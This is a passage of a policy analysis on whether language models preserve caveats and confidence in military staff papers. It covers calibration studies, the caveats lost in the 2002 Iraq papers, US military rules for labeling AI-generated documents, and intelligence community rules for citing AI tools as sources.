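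Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each of 13 models used the same hedge for a consistent level of its own confidence. They had each model answer the same question many times, treated answers that rarely contradicted one another as a sign of confidence, and calculated the average confidence behind each hedge. The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions, but on a different set the same hedge often went with a different level of confidence. The models ranked hedges in a similar order across subjects, but for most of them this depended heavily on including unhedged answers in the ranking. Without those answers, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

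A model may use "likely" for one probability in a paragraph about fuel and for a different one in a paragraph about enemy intentions. Consistent answers also don't guarantee accuracy, because a model can repeat the same error every time.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with how often they were right when finding answers in a folder of invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol typically reported about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. In ICD 203's terms, it was "almost certain" when it should have been "very likely". Claude Fable 5 did better. On the answers it was surest of, it stated about 94 percent confidence and was right 89 to 95 percent of the time, depending on how much irrelevant material was in the folder. The test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez works for a company in this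 field. Sánchez also found that the grading software had marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gap for GPT-5.6 Sol may be smaller.

Forecasts are closer to what an intelligence section produces, but the evidence on them is older. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GPT-4o never predicted that a conflict would escalate in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five real escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that was not given the countries' names caught all five, with roughly three false alarms for each. GPT-4o is long out of date, so this is weak evidence about the models on GenAI.mil. But the better models get, the more a staff will be inclined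 to trust their probability words, and an editor who faithfully preserves "likely" cannot tell from the text whether it was justified.

### The Iraq papers of 2002

The 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons left out "We judge that" and the caveat about the chemical stockpile, among other things. The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, which couldn't read the more careful classified version.

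The white paper also left out who disagreed. In the classified estimate, the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq wanted its aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. The white paper attributed the claim to "most" specialists and the doubts to "some". A reader couldn't tell that "some" included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading experts on the centrifuges in question. The head of Air Force intelligence had disputed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons, and the white paper omitted this dissent entirely. The committee pointed out that the dissenters on both subjects were widely regarded as the main experts. A count of agencies for and against wouldn't have shown this, so readers needed the names to judge how much weight to give the dissent.

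The drafters also added the possibility of an attack on the US homeland to a sentence about how Iraq could deliver biological agents. The matching sentence in the classified estimate didn't mention such an attack. The committee found that the addition conveyed a greater threat to the United States than the estimate supported.

In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on classified assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces agreed intelligence judgments for ministers. Lord Butler's official review of the intelligence in 2004 found that the dossier did not clearly convey the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence. Readers may have thought the intelligence behind the judgments was fuller and firmer than it was. The review called this a serious weakness.

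The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes. Intelligence officials believed that the report behind this claim referred to short-range battlefield weapons. Neither the dossier nor the classified assessment said so, and Butler's review criticized both for the omission. Even a careful editor of the dossier could not have preserved this qualification, because the assessment didn't contain it.

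These papers lost caveats even though the officials who wrote them were experienced, had the classified originals and could call the analysts, so banning language models wouldn't stop staffs from losing caveats. The problem may be smaller in an ordinary headquarters, because both governments were making a public case and a commander's staff usually isn't. But a staff that has already settled on a preferred plan may be under some of the same pressure.

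### Which caveats can go

Staffs have good reason to cut caveats. A commander with ten minutes can't weigh forty of them, and listing them all on a slide makes the two that matter hard to find. ODNI requires a clear main message up front. Some caveats, such as "the situation may change", are true of everything and mainly protect the author. Too much hedging can also make a well-supported judgment look weak, which may lead a commander to delay unnecessarily.

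Staffs need a way to choose which caveats to keep when they shorten a paper. ICD 203 requires analysts to state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Staffs can adapt this rule by asking whether the commander would do something different if the doubt turned out to be justified. If so, the caveat should stay next to the claim all the way to the slide. Otherwise, it can stay in the running estimate, where someone can look it up.

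Suppose the commander in the brigade example is deciding whether to move the reserve. On some common scale, moving it means a loss of 5, and leaving it in place when the brigade attacks means a loss of 10. For simplicity, the brigade attacks whenever it is ready. If p is the chance of an attack, the expected loss from leaving the reserve in place is 10p. The commander should move it when 10p is greater than 5, or when p is above 50 percent.

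The fuel assumption passes the test. If the fuel never arrived, the brigade can't attack and the reserve should stay. Losing the assumption also leads to a mistake here, because a commander who hears "likely, about 65 percent" moves the reserve, even though the true figure of 46 percent is too low to justify the move. The missing reports on the tanks also pass if bad news about the tanks would push the estimate below 50 percent. The editor can cut a doubt about the exact hour at which the patrol saw the convoy if it would lower the estimate only from 65 to 60 percent, because the commander would move the reserve either way.

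Which caveats matter depends on the decision. If leaving the reserve in place could lead to a loss of 50 instead of 10, the commander should move it whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 percent, and the missing tank reports might no longer matter. The fuel caveat still would, because a brigade without fuel can't attack. Keeping it also helps the staff see that they next need to find out whether the convoy arrived.

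An editor applying the test often doesn't know exactly what the commander is deciding, and another headquarters may reuse the paper for a different decision, so a caveat cut from the slide must remain in the estimate. The drafter usually knows best how much a doubt matters and should mark the one or two vital caveats before the paper goes up the chain. If five or six caveats pass the test, the main claim is probably too strong, and the summary should say that the staff doesn't know yet.

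Someone also has to check that the chosen caveats survived. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers six questions for comparing a summary with its source, including whether the summary presents a tentative claim as certain or a hypothesis as established fact. A staff could use a model for this check, with some care. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the level of certainty correctly 78 percent of the time when Du and colleagues asked it directly, far more often than it preserved that level in its own summaries. But in *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning research into policy briefs, models acting as checkers often accepted overstated claims as fully supported.

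Neither kind of checker can restore a caveat that was missing from the first draft. An officer who gets "likely to be ready within 72 hours" from a model, without conditions, has to work out what the estimate depends on and then check the reports for those conditions, such as the availability of fuel.

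## Which documents US military rules say should be labeled as AI-generated

A commander who knew that a language model had drafted the claim about the 14th Brigade could ask what the claim depended on before moving the reserve. The simplest way to tell the commander is to label the document with a visible statement that AI helped produce it. The US military has labeling rules, but the ones for staff papers are weaker than the one for press releases. No public rule clearly requires staff to keep the label when text moves from one staff document into the next.

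### "Encouraged", "should" and "responsible for"

The Defense Department issued its first department-wide guidance on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or other content) in October 2023. The department kept the guidance internal, but a spokesperson summarized it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The summary's only line on labeling was that "appropriate labeling is encouraged" for documents that people create with the help of these tools. An officer who omits the label would not violate this guidance. The department also encouraged the services to publish stricter guidance.

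The Army went further in June 2024, when its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, signed the *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024). It covers the Army's headquarters and major commands, the Army National Guard and the Reserve. Users "should label" any document they produce "in whole or in part" with the output of generative AI tools. Garciga also told users to apply their "best judgment" about adding a citation, considering how important transparency is in each case.

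The memo's glossary defines neither "label" nor "citation", and the two sentences can be read in two ways. The more natural reading is that every such document should have a label, and users decide whether to add a formal citation of the tool as well. But the spokesperson who summarized the 2023 guidance put labeling under the heading "Citation", as if the two words meant the same thing. If they do, the second sentence greatly weakens the first, and an officer who thinks transparency is unimportant for an internal annex could leave the label off.

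The memo also doesn't specify the label's wording or placement, or whether it should identify the model or the passages the model wrote, so a line reading "AI used" at the bottom of page forty would comply. The U.S. Army guidance is clearer about checking. Users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", and they are responsible for the products and decisions they make with the tools' help.

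The *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NAVMC 5239.1, December 2024) copies the Army's passage almost word for word, but it makes Marines "responsible for labeling" documents that they create in whole or in part with AI output. This is firmer than the Army's "should", because a superior can ask a particular Marine why the label is missing. The publication is still guidance, though, and it sets no specific penalty for leaving off a label. It also keeps the Army's sentence about citations and best judgment unchanged.

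There may be a stricter department-wide rule that outsiders can't read. In July 2024 the department's chief digital and AI officer (CDAO) issued a memo of guidelines and guardrails for generative AI, but the department gives it only to authorized personnel who ask in writing. The CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a public toolkit based on the memo, meant for people who lead AI projects rather than for officers drafting annexes. The Marine guidance, issued five months after the memo, cites it. If the memo had contained a firm labeling rule, the Marines would probably have repeated it, but this is only indirect evidence.

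### Newer messages that leave labels out

All of these rules are older than GenAI.mil. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a service-wide message numbered MARADMIN 018/26, announced the platform in January 2026. It requires personnel to evaluate and verify the platform's output before using it officially and makes the user "accountable for any products derived from the system", but it does not mention labels.

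The newest message refers readers to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the duty to verify. That earlier message doesn't mention labels either, but it links to the December 2024 guidance, which does. A Marine who starts with the newest message therefore has to open two more documents to find out about labeling.

The Marine labeling rule still appears to be in force. MARADMIN 018/26 replaced only the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), which announced the language models Marines could use. The December 2024 guidance stays in effect until the Marine Corps supersedes it, rescinds it or incorporates it into policy. The Army's memo has a similar clause, and the Army doesn't seem to have published a replacement. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence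 Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires AI system owners to keep prompts and AI-generated content as records, but it doesn't add a labeling requirement for drafters.

The Marine Corps has been inconsistent about whether a September 2023 Navy memo on generative AI is current. Its 2024 guidance lists the memo as superseded, but its 2026 message cites it as a basis for moving everyone to GenAI.mil.

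The Navy's recent memos are about getting people to use AI tools. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a January memo that gave all Navy and Marine organizations until April 30 to switch to GenAI.mil. SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* describes a spring memo on training that promises recognition for people who achieve "the greatest measurable time savings through AI implementation". Neither account mentions labels. Navy leaders asked people to write down the time they save, so some sailors will have a record of using AI, but it won't be attached to the documents they drafted.

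The Air Force doesn't seem to have a public labeling rule for staff papers. Before GenAI.mil, its personnel used a chatbot called NIPRGPT. When the Air Force prepared to shut it down, DefenseScoop reported that users' chat histories would be lost, although finished memos and slides should already have been in official storage. Unless users exported their chats in time, nobody can now look up which of those memos and slides the chatbot helped write. According to Errick, a reporter at Federal News Network, an early Space Force memo prohibited generative AI in any work publication, so there was nothing to label. The Space Force has since adopted GenAI.mil.

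GenAI.mil's terms of use could set one labeling rule for every service, but no public copy of them seems to be available.

The words on a label may also become less consistent. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Army and Marine rules don't fix the wording of a label, so one staff section could write "AI" and another "super intelligence", and someone searching a headquarters' files for "AI" would miss text labeled with the new term. A commander might also trust a paragraph too much if its label attributes it to a super intelligence.

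### The notice owed to the public

The rules are much more detailed for text released to the public. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (DoD Instruction 5400.19) took effect on July 28, 2025. It covers public affairs work across the whole department, such as news releases, articles, photographs and social media posts, and expressly excludes all other uses of AI from its scope.

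Department personnel "will provide notice" to the public when generative AI created content central to the final product, or when people would probably misunderstand the information or be concerned about it without a notice. They will also provide notice when someone used AI in any way on an official text for public release, such as an article, that carries that person's byline or that the department presents as that person's creative work. When AI only edited the text, for example to improve its flow, personnel "should consider" a notice.

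The instruction also contains a decision matrix. Its columns separate central AI content from AI editing. Its three rows cover information about national security, sensitive operations or public safety; routine operations described in non-standard wording; and routine operations described in standard or template wording. All three rows say "Notice required" for central content and "Notice recommended" for editing. The sensitivity of the subject therefore makes no difference, and whether a notice is required depends almost entirely on the word "central", which the Department of Defense doesn't define. An AI-written paragraph on the cause of a training accident is clearly central to a news release about the accident, but a closing paragraph on the unit's history is harder to classify.

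The department ties the notices to cases where they are "necessary to protect public trust". That phrase would not excuse an office from labeling a document whose central content was written by AI, because the matrix never makes a notice optional in that case. Individual components may write their own matrix, but it must be stricter.

A notice has to state the purpose or extent of the AI use, and that relevant personnel reviewed the information and verified it as appropriate for release. The department's example begins "This information includes elements of AI-generated content" and adds that personnel reviewed and edited those elements for appropriateness and compliance with policy. This wording gives little of the information the instruction itself requires, because "elements" could mean one sentence or nine-tenths of an article. A review for appropriateness also isn't necessarily a check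 for accuracy. The instruction suggests that reviewers confirm who said what, use authoritative sources and look for newer information, but only as criteria that an office "may" include.

Public affairs staff must also be able to identify, if asked, which parts of a product generative AI created. This requirement is more useful than the notice itself, because staff can only meet it if they kept track while drafting. No comparable requirement applies to the staff section that writes a commander's intelligence annex.

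Some public affairs offices face stricter rules. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bars Marine communicators from using AI to create news stories for the public. It also requires them to note any AI color correction of a photograph in the caption and the file's metadata. Peck's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* reports that the National Guard Bureau issued its own public affairs memo on July 20, 2026, and planned to send it to Guard public affairs offices around the country to consider for their own procedures.

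### Why the public gets a firmer rule than the commander

Suppose an Army engineer uses a model to draft a paragraph about whether a flooded bridge is safe, and the headquarters uses the paragraph in two documents. The first is a news release telling residents which roads are open. The paragraph is central content there, so the instruction requires a notice. The second is the annex that tells the commander which vehicles can cross. There the engineer "should" label the paragraph but doesn't have to, even though the commander may be about to send a 70-ton tank over the bridge.

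Under the instruction, the Department of Defense requires AI notices only on information for release to the public. For other uses, a public affairs office needs only a "strong justification" that the output will contribute to its mission. A public affairs officer can therefore give the commander an AI-written analysis of press coverage without a notice, unless the service's own labeling guidance calls for one.

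There are reasons to treat the public and commanders differently. The department says its notices are needed to keep the public's trust in official information, and a commander, unlike a resident reading a news release, can question the staff who drafted a document. Commanders can also make the rule stricter. Garciga told Army commands to develop their own processes for governing these tools, so a commander could change "should" to "must" by adding one line to the headquarters' standing procedures. The Army's rule is also broader in one respect, because it applies to any document that AI helped create, even if the AI content isn't central.

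These reasons are fairly convincing for a small staff. In a large one, the commander usually questions the briefer, who in the brigade example had seen only the slide. The chief constable in the Birmingham case could ask anyone in his force about the invented match but still gave Parliament the wrong explanation. A commander's questions help only if someone lower in the staff recorded what the model did, and the guidance for staff papers makes that record less likely.

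The difference in wording could also matter little in practice. A headquarters whose chief of staff sends back unlabeled drafts will probably label its papers more consistently under "should" than a careless one does under "will". There don't seem to be public figures on how often Army and Marine staffs label their papers, or how often public affairs offices comply with the instruction.

### What counts as "in whole or in part"

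The Army and Marine texts give no examples of documents that need a label. The table applies their wording, and that of the public affairs instruction, to five cases staffs will often encounter. These are interpretations, and a military lawyer might disagree with some of them.

| Case | Army and Marine guidance | Public affairs instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A model corrects the grammar | Label, on a literal reading | Notice recommended; required for a bylined text |
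| A person fills in a model's outline | Probably label | Unclear; required for a bylined text |
| A person completely rewrites a machine draft | Probably label | Unclear; required for a bylined text |
| A model summarizes a human text | Label the summary | Notice required if the summary is central |
| A person builds a slide from a labeled annex | Arguably label, but nobody clearly has the duty | Doesn't apply to a commander's briefing |

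Read literally, the rule requires a label even for proofreading, because when an officer pastes a page into a chat window and asks for corrections, the model writes the whole page again, even if it changes only two commas. Labels would then soon appear on nearly everything. But a request to tidy the language can also change the meaning. Belem and colleagues found that models often changed how certain a sentence sounded when asked only to paraphrase it. The officer therefore has to compare the two versions to know whether "may" has become "will". If only commas have changed, the officer could leave off the label without depriving the commander of anything useful.

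Whether an outline needs a label is less obvious. Suppose a model proposes three enemy courses of action as headings, and an officer writes everything under them from patrol reports. Each sentence has a human author and a source, but the model chose the three options, and if the enemy has a fourth, the staff may never consider it. A label seems right because the outline is AI output and the document keeps its structure. However, a label that says only "prepared with AI assistance" would lead the commander to doubt the sentences, which are fine, instead of the list of options. "AI proposed the list of enemy options" would be much more helpful and is hardly longer.

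The rule covers documents made even partly with AI output, which is broad enough to include one that began as a machine draft, even if an officer then rewrote every sentence. The officer may feel entitled to drop the label, and a comparison of the two texts might find no matching phrases, but the draft's claims can survive the rewriting. If the model made up the 72 hours in the brigade estimate, rewording the sentence gives the figure no more support. It would help the commander more to know whether the officer checked the figure against the reports, but neither service's rule makes the label depend on that.

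The model-written executive summary is the clearest case for a label, though staffs may be reluctant to add one because all the facts came from people. The model still selected which facts to leave out, and it may have made the rest sound more certain, as the models Du and colleagues tested often did. The summary may also be the only page the commander reads. The annexes behind it don't need a label just because a model summarized them.

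The words "in part" cause another problem when a planning officer merges the work of several sections. Suppose eight sections contribute to a plan, and each has a 50 percent chance of having used a model for at least one sentence. If the sections decide independently, the chance that the plan contains some AI output is 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6 percent. If each section's chance is 20 percent, the result is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83 percent. Nearly every large plan would then need a label, and the label would give the commander almost no information about any particular paragraph. Labeling individual sections or passages would avoid this, but neither the Army nor the Marine Corps asks for it.

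### Whether a label follows the text into the next document

The slide built from a labeled annex is the hardest of the five cases, and it matters most to a commander, who may see only the slide. Both services make "system users", the people who operate the AI tool, responsible for labeling. An officer who shortens a labeled annex into a slide by hand hasn't used the tool. The slide may still contain AI output, so arguably someone should label it, but the original drafter has the clearest duty, and the drafter doesn't control the slide and may never see it.

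The same gap appears one step earlier in the brigade example. The action officer labeled the running estimate properly, but the section chief left the label out of the annex. Under the Army's wording, it's hard to say that either broke a rule.

The public affairs instruction requires AI labels to be passed on in two narrow cases. Staff who post, share or amplify information on official websites and social media accounts must include any AI notice from the original. This covers reposting a text but not writing a new one based on it. If generative AI made or altered an image, the final product must keep the metadata recording this.

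The Department of Defense also anticipated that labels on images might be removed. Public affairs staff must rework any AI illustration that might pass for a photograph, so that people wouldn't mistake it for one even if another user removed its label and metadata. Text has no equivalent safeguard, because a writer can't easily make a paragraph look machine-made without making it worse.

When staffs draw on classified passages to write a new document, they mark it with the classification of those passages. No public rule requires them to carry over AI labels in the same way.

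### The warning rule that lapsed in June 2026

For a while, readers inside the government had firmer protection. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from issuing reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without enough warning for readers to recognize this. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* points out that agencies could still issue such reports with the warning.

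The rule was narrow, since a few human-written sentences might have been enough to keep a report from counting as "solely" AI-generated. It also applied only to AI used as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified networks, so it may not have covered an officer drafting on an unclassified one. Within those limits, it was an outright prohibition meant to ensure that readers knew a report was AI-generated.

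*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance". It doesn't name the 2024 framework, but the rescission almost certainly covers it because the Biden administration wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25.

The new memorandum contains no labeling requirement. It emphasizes faster adoption, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". The fact sheet also mentions agreements from May 2026 to put the products of eight AI companies on the department's classified networks. The warning rule therefore lapsed while language models were moving onto the kind of network it was written for.

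A replacement could still come. The White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy has to include implementation and reporting requirements and should match the rules for civilian systems as far as appropriate. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, although the policy may exist in restricted form. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, and that annex could contain marking rules.

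Once the policy is out, the Secretary of War must align the department's policies and guidance with the memorandum and review them every year. That would be a good time to make the labeling that the Army says "should" be done mandatory, and to state whether a passage copied onto a slide must keep its label. But officials under orders to remove unnecessary barriers to AI could just as easily decide that the label is one of them.

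## How intelligence sourcing rules treat a language model

A label shows a commander that a machine was involved, but not what a claim depends on. US intelligence agencies have long required analysts to show what their claims depend on, and since December 2024 their rules have also covered AI tools. The two main directives both cite, as part of their legal authority, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2004, five months after the Senate committee published its findings on the Iraq estimate. The rules apply to intelligence agencies and don't cover most of the staff papers a commander reads, but they are probably the US government's most developed guidance on how to cite a language model.

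### Source, method or author

A language model can serve as a source, a method or an author, and a writer citing it should disclose different things for each role.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive usually called ICD 206, defines a source as "an originator or discrete parcel of data or information" that contributes to the basis for analysis. Its examples include people, documents, databases and tweets. A model's answer easily fits this definition. A writer who treats the model as a source has to identify it, describe its reliability and save its answer so that a reader can look it up.

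A method is a way of getting from information to a conclusion, such as a statistical test or software that counts vehicles in a photograph. If a language model counts as a method, the documents given to it are still the sources. The writer would disclose which model they used, what documents and instructions it received, and how often it makes mistakes on similar work.

An author chooses the words and answers for them. A model can write passages but can't take responsibility for them, so the writer would disclose which passages the model wrote and which person is responsible. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive known as ICD 505, keeps intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Similarly, the Modern Language Association, which sets a widely used scholarly citation style, tells writers to cite an AI tool whenever they use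 its content but not to treat it as an author, according to UBC Library.

One model can play all of these roles in a single afternoon:

| What an officer asks the model to do | Its role | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Give a tank's range from memory | Source | The model, version, date, question and saved answer, or preferably a manual that confirms the figure |
| Summarize two uploaded reports | Method | Both reports, the model, the instructions and who compared the summary with the reports |
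| Reword a finished paragraph | Author of the wording | That a model reworded it and who checked the meaning |
| Estimate from two reports how soon a brigade could attack | Method, and source of the estimate | Both reports, the model, and that the estimate is the model's |

The invented 14th Brigade estimate belongs in the last row. Neither report contained the 65 percent figure. If the officer cites only the reports, a reader will think they support it, while a reader who sees only the model cited may mistake a guess for evidence. An honest citation would be something like "The model estimated 65 percent from reports 12 and 17, and the section has not made its own estimate." If the officer then works through the reports and reaches the same figure, the officer can present it as the section's judgment.

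If a document cites both a model and the report that the model summarized, a reader who sees two endnotes may count two agreeing sources when the report is the only one.

### What an analyst owes the reader

ICD 203, the directive that sets the probability scale, also contains nine standards for analysis. Under one of them, products should identify the "underlying sources and methodologies" behind their judgments and describe their quality. Because this covers methods as well as sources, analysts should disclose a model's use even if they consider it only a tool. ODNI gives much less detail on how to describe a method than on how to describe a source. Under another standard, analysts should keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgments. This is harder when a model drafts the text, because it can present a fact from a report and an inference with no clear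 basis in the same wording.

ICD 203 also defines accuracy partly by whether the message a customer receives is "the one the analyst intended to send". The brigade estimate failed that test at the executive summary, even though the drafter had done nothing wrong.

ICD 206 contains the mechanics. Its basic unit is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one each time the text cites a source directly, and each time a judgment, estimate, alternative view or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives:

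- its own classification marking
- the originator, author, producer or owner of the information
- an identifier precise enough to find the source
- the title
- the date
- the page number, if there is one
- the classification of the information the analyst took from the source
- the classification of the whole source
- a source descriptor, unless the main text already has it

The citation should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. This rule is a good remedy for layering. If the Iraq analysts had cited the tanker truck sighting instead of the assessments built on it, readers could have seen how little evidence supported those assessments.

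The same rule works well for a model that summarizes uploaded files, because the analyst can cite the files. It works badly for a model that answers from its training data, because nobody can tell which documents produced the answer, so the analyst has to look for one that supports the claim. If there isn't one, the claim probably shouldn't be in the product.

A source descriptor is a brief note on what makes a source more or less reliable, such as its age, its access to the events, its possible bias or the chance that an enemy planted it. ODNI prefers that analysts put it in the main text, where people will read it. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the report and must disclose and explain any substantial change. This guards against the kind of drift that experiments have found in models' paraphrases. If a report describes an informant as having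 "indirect access" and a model shortens this to "access", the analyst must either restore "indirect" or justify leaving it out.

Analysts can also write a source summary statement, which assesses all the sources together. It covers their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and which ones meaningfully support or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but doesn't require them. If eight contributors to an assessment had all used the same model, analysts could use the statement to warn readers that the contributors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

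When an analyst cites a source that is short-lived or that the agency doesn't store systematically, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. ODNI's examples include a phone conversation and "a chat session transcript". In 2015 the drafters presumably had in mind chats between people, but the words fit a conversation with a chatbot just as well. For a product with a stated time horizon, such as a national estimate, the agency keeps the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

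Keeping a transcript for a year is enough for a reader who has a question the next month, but the transcript may be gone if an inquiry starts two years later. When NIPRGPT shut down, its Air Force users had no guarantee that their transcripts would be kept for even a year.

### The 2024 standard for citing AI

The AI rules are in a more detailed document, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which took effect on December 2, 2024. It applies ICD 206 to public and commercial information, and to open-source intelligence, which analysts derive entirely from such information. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network, and did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research's guide to the standard.

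The standard treats AI tools as sources. Pangea Research explains this by comparing a model to a human informant. The model's training data corresponds to the informant's access, its accuracy rate to the informant's reliability, and its known ways of failing to the informant's limitations. The comparison is helpful except on access. A case officer can say that an informant works in a particular ministry, but an analyst usually can't say what a commercial model learned from, because developers publish little about their training data.

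Zubic's compliance checklist, *ICS 206–01*, tells analysts to record the tool's name, its performance, the origin of its training data, and the model version and relevant parameters, in addition to the usual author, title, date and address. The guide from Pangea Research also stresses recording the prompt and any standing instructions given to the system, because changing either can change the answer.

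Zubic's examples of performance measures are precision (the share of a tool's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). Both make sense for software that spots vehicles in satellite images, but they are hard to apply to prose, which has no agreed list of correct findings. The nearest equivalent for a summary would be a measurement like the one Du and colleagues made for hospital handoffs. An analyst is unlikely to have such a figure for the model and documents being used.

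One of the standard's own sample source descriptors doesn't describe the source's quality, although descriptors are supposed to. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for the data company Babel Street, reproduces the sample, which is for a generative AI source. It names an invented platform and quotes the prompt, which requests a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The reader learns what the analyst asked for, but not whether the report was accurate or whether the magazine's articles exist. An analyst who copied this example would give the reader little basis for judging the report, unless other fields of the endnote supplied the missing information.

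The standard's requirements vary by product. According to Pangea Research, an assessment that contains analytic judgment needs full citations with descriptors, a curated report such as a daily media summary needs to identify its sources, and an internal research collection needs only good record-keeping. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the standard also covers all-source analysis, which combines secret and open information. The standard implements ICD 206, which covers only products on an official list, so Mason's claim that the standard applies to every intelligence product seems too broad.

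The standard also leaves a gap for secret material. It applies when a model summarizes forty newspaper articles. For a summary of forty secret patrol reports, ICD 206 still requires endnotes to the reports, but it isn't clear that the analyst has to list the prompt and the model version.

Staffs could usefully borrow the standard's rule for information that comes through a middleman. When a data company sells information it didn't create, the citation should state who created it, where the original is and what the company changed. A similar rule for staff papers would have required the planning officer in the brigade example to record the change from "assuming it has received fuel" to "now refueled". Writing that down might have made the officer notice the mistake.

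### A sample endnote for a machine summary

Suppose an intelligence agency takes part in the division's exercise and publishes an assessment of the 14th Brigade that includes the sentence "Local news articles since April 20 mention no repairs to the brigade's tanks." The exercise planners wrote the articles, and the analyst had a model go through them instead of reading them all. The invented endnote below combines the fields in ICD 206 with those that Zubic and Pangea Research list for AI. "U" stands for unclassified.

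> (U) Exercise Intelligence Agency, Ground Forces Branch. Record GF-512. "Tank repairs in the Northern District", model-generated summary of 40 news articles, May 4. Information used: U. Whole source: U. Descriptor: ExampleChat 4 generated this summary on default settings with web access off. The prompt was "List every tank repair mentioned in these articles, with the article number." The developer has not disclosed the training data. In our test on similar articles, the model found 88 percent of repairs, and 94 percent of the repairs it listed were real. An analyst read 10 of the 40 articles and found no missed repairs. Record GF-512 holds the articles and the full answer.

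A reader with access to the agency's files can open the record, compare the model's answer with the sentence in the assessment, and search the articles for the word "tank". They can also run the prompt again, though the answer may differ, and the agency may have replaced the model by then.

The reader can also use the 88 percent figure. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is an even chance that one of the articles mentions a repair. The model would miss it 12 percent of the time, so once the model has reported no repairs, the chance that an article mentions one falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.5), or about 11 percent. (This ignores the small chance that the model would have invented a repair.) The analyst's own check adds less than it seems to, because if the model missed a repair in one article, there was only a one in four chance that the analyst had read it.

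The endnote shows only one prompt, so a reader can't tell whether the analyst tried five and kept the most convenient answer. Readers also can't check the 88 percent figure without the branch's test data. The biggest weakness, which the descriptor should mention but doesn't, is unrelated to AI. Local newspapers may not report tank repairs, in which case even a perfect summary of their coverage would be poor evidence about the tanks.

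### Telling recipients that AI was involved

Readers who skip the endnotes may still get a warning. Under ICD 505, which ODNI signed in January 2025, agencies "shall" tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the intelligence data they receive. This is firmer than the Army's "should", and "substantially influenced" seems broad enough to cover an assessment that a person wrote around a model's main conclusion. But ODNI doesn't define the phrase, and agencies can omit the notice to protect operations, security, or their sources and methods.

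The directive's notice rule doesn't cover a free public AI tool that an analyst lawfully uses, without modification, on the same terms as everyone else. An agency therefore needn't give notice of the tools it controls least, though the analyst may still have to cite them. The directive also excludes AI that a parent department supplies, but only if the agency doesn't use it for intelligence and doesn't host it on intelligence networks. An analyst at a Defense Department intelligence agency would therefore appear to owe readers a notice for an assessment drafted on GenAI.mil, but not for a travel memo.

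In addition to the notice, agencies must keep AI inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also design their AI systems, where relevant, so that analysts can meet the standards in ICD 203 and ICD 206.

The best-known example of such a notice is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's "machine-generated GEOINT" label, which the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, described in 2025. An agency spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software writes each label from information in the product. Whitworth suggested that his agency was the first of the 18 in the intelligence community to label products this way routinely.

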